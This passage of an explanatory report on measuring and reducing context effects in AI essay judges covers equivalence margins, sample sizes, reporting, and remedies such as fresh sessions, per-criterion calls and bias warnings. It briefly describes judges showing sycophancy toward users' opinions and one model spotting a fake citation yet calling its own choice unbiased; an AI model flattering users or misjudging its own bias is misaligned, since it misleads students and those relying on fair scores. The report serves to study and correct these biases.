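If the real shift is zero, a study needs about 88 essays for an 80% chance of showing that the shift is within 0.25 points in either direction. If the real shift is 0.1 points, it needs about 176, because the average is closer to the 0.25-point limit.

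The margin should be based on the decision the scores will inform. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example: patients with back pain notice an improvement of about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points out of 100, partly because human annotators typically disagree by more than that. Annotator disagreement is a weaker justification when scores are compared with a pass mark, because a shared shift moves every student's score in the same direction, while disagreements between annotators may cancel out.

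A school can instead work out how many students would pass or fail because of a shift in scores. If scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.5 and an average equal to the pass mark, a shift of 0.25 points changes the result for about 7% of students. A school that would accept changed results for only 2% of students needs a margin of 0.075 points and about 975 essays.

Dubois and colleagues describe a Bayesian alternative, the *region of practical equivalence*, which is a range of effects treated as negligible. Their statistical model measures effects in log-odds, and they mention a common convention that sets this range from −0.18 to 0.18. An effect of 0.18 would raise a borderline essay's chance of passing from 50% to 54%, so a school should decide whether it considers that change negligible before using the convention.

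Scores for individual essays can shift between conversations even when the average scores are equivalent. If the shifts average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.8, about a fifth of essays still move by more than a point. The school therefore has to report the spread of the shifts as well as their average.

### What to report

- The model version, dates, temperature, number of runs and full text of every condition.
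- The number of essays, any groups among them, and the average and spread of their fresh-session scores.
- The average shift in points for every planned comparison, with an interval based on essays, and the equivalence margin chosen in advance.
- The standard deviations of the item-specific shifts and of repeated scores.
- How many essays crossed the pass mark and how much the ranking changed.
- The share of unreadable replies in each condition. In Temkit's experiment it was 9.7% in fresh sessions and 6.3% after mostly-no histories, so leaving such replies out can itself create a difference between conditions.

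### Which remedy fits which error?

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session for each item | Shifts from earlier turns | Loses information about the rest of the class |
| Removing earlier scores and opinions | Anchoring and sycophancy | Loses any real evidence they contain |
| Interleaving items | Drift that favours one group of items | A shift that affects all items remains |
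| Averaging runs | Run-to-run variation | One call per run |
| Averaging contexts | Shifts that differ between contexts | One call per context, and shared shifts remain |
| One call per criterion | Halo between criteria | One call per criterion |
| Re-scoring a fixed set after updates | Detects version changes but does not correct them | At least 20 essays per update |
| Comparisons instead of scores | Common shifts | Position bias, and no absolute scores |
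| Telling the judge to ignore the context | Part of the context's influence | Almost free, but unreliable |

Using fresh sessions and removing metadata are the best remedies where possible, because they remove the cause of the shift. When each item is a separate request, a running conversation usually costs more than fresh sessions, although Temkit describes it as the cheaper option. Suppose the instructions take 500 tokens and each of 50 essays takes 1,000. Fresh sessions use 75,000 input tokens, while a running conversation uses 1.3 million because every request includes all the earlier essays. Even if the provider charged only a tenth of the price for repeated text, the conversation would cost more than twice as much. Putting all 50 essays in a single request uses about a third fewer tokens than fresh sessions, but the model then sees the other essays when it scores each one.

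Averaging scores across contexts makes sense mainly when the context can't be removed. If an earlier score of 3 lowers the next score by as much as an earlier 9 raises it, averaging the two resulting scores cancels those effects. It doesn't cancel the general strictness that any earlier score may cause.

If a known context shifts every score by about the same amount, the school can instead correct the average using essays that people have marked. Sunkavalli tested this on differences between judges, not between contexts. Ten human-marked essays gave about three quarters of the improvement that 100 did. A more flexible correction that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse than adjusting only the average.

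The number of essays needed to check an update depends on the size of the change. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays three times each detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a drop of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

### One call per criterion

Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the halo effect. Separate requests also prevent the order of the criteria from affecting the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied this order in prompts that scored several criteria at once. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, each covering one judge and one criterion. The effect is therefore widespread, but it may still be small.

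Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily improve judgments. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. Judging each criterion in a separate call barely changed the judges' agreement with people when they returned only verdicts, but lowered it by 3.0 points on a 100-point measure when they also wrote reasons. This may be because thinking about one criterion gives the judge useful information about another. The judges were choosing between answers, so the effect on the accuracy of numeric scores could differ.

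### Comparisons instead of scores

Comparisons remove shifts that affect both pieces of work equally, but they may be more sensitive to other influences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested features that judges tend to like but that don't improve an answer. Adding them reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% when the judges gave absolute scores. Some of that gap may come from near-ties.

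The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of essays. Ranking 50 essays by comparing every pair in both orders takes 2,450 calls, while scoring each essay once takes 50. The ranking still doesn't show which essays pass.

### Warnings and self-criticism

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the total shift in GPT-4.1's scores. Yin, Wu and colleagues report better results for choices between answers in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). They tested two remedies on seven kinds of bias. In the first, the prompt named the bias before the judge chose. In the second, the judge criticised its first choice for signs of that bias and then chose again. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer in the two tests most relevant to outside opinions.

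| Cue | Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| Majority opinion | gpt-oss-120b | 88.4% | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Majority opinion | Gemma 4 26B | 90.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Invented authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Invented authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Invented authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

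The warning worked better against invented citations, correcting 62 of Claude's 106 original mistakes, while self-criticism corrected only 28. Claude often identified a citation as fake but still concluded that its first choice was unbiased.

The authority test makes warnings look better than they may be in practice. The invented citations always supported the wrong answer, so a judge could have improved by discounting every citation. A fair test would attach citations to the correct answer half the time. A test of warnings about users' opinions would likewise need to include correct opinions, since users are sometimes right.

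A school that asks a model to look for bias should name the influence it is worried about, because a general request did little against two of the biases Yin and colleagues tested. With the general request, Claude's accuracy stayed at 95.4% on majority opinions and rose only from 78.8% to 80.8% on invented authority. Yin and colleagues conclude that a general request works nearly as well as naming the specific bias, but their results support this for only some biases.

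### Clearer instructions and favourite numbers

If earlier essays affect scores because the instructions leave the standard vague, a more detailed scoring guide might help. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, had a model reason repeatedly about items that people had rated, and kept only the reasoning that led to the human rating. A language model then turned the common patterns into step-by-step instructions and a fuller description of each score. With the new guides, the judges agreed more with people and with one another. Choi and colleagues found that more detailed criteria made judges less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

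Neither study varied the conversation. A clear scale may not be enough to prevent context effects, since Chen and colleagues found contrast effects between passages even though their instructions defined every score.

Some judges are also biased toward certain numbers, whatever they are scoring. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures this bias by prompting the model for random numbers, then lowers the probability of the overused numbers when the model scores work. The method outperformed existing ones on four tasks with five models. But because it measures the bias with separate prompts, it wouldn't detect one that appears only after a user mentions a 9.

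### Untested remedies

No published study appears to have tested whether a user's self-rating has less effect on a numeric score when the model criticizes its own scoring, scores each criterion in a separate call, or uses a more detailed scoring guide. Averaging scores over high and low self-ratings also appears to be untested, as does giving every fresh session the same few marked essays. Those essays could replace the information a model loses when it no longer sees the rest of the class's work.

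The school can test any of these remedies by running the ten-condition study with and without it. A good remedy should reduce the gap between the low and high conditions. Detecting a reduction of 0.25 points takes about 161 essays if the gaps with and without the remedy are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.8 across essays. The school should also compare the fresh-session scores with and without the remedy, because a remedy can change those too, as the warning to GPT-4.1 did.
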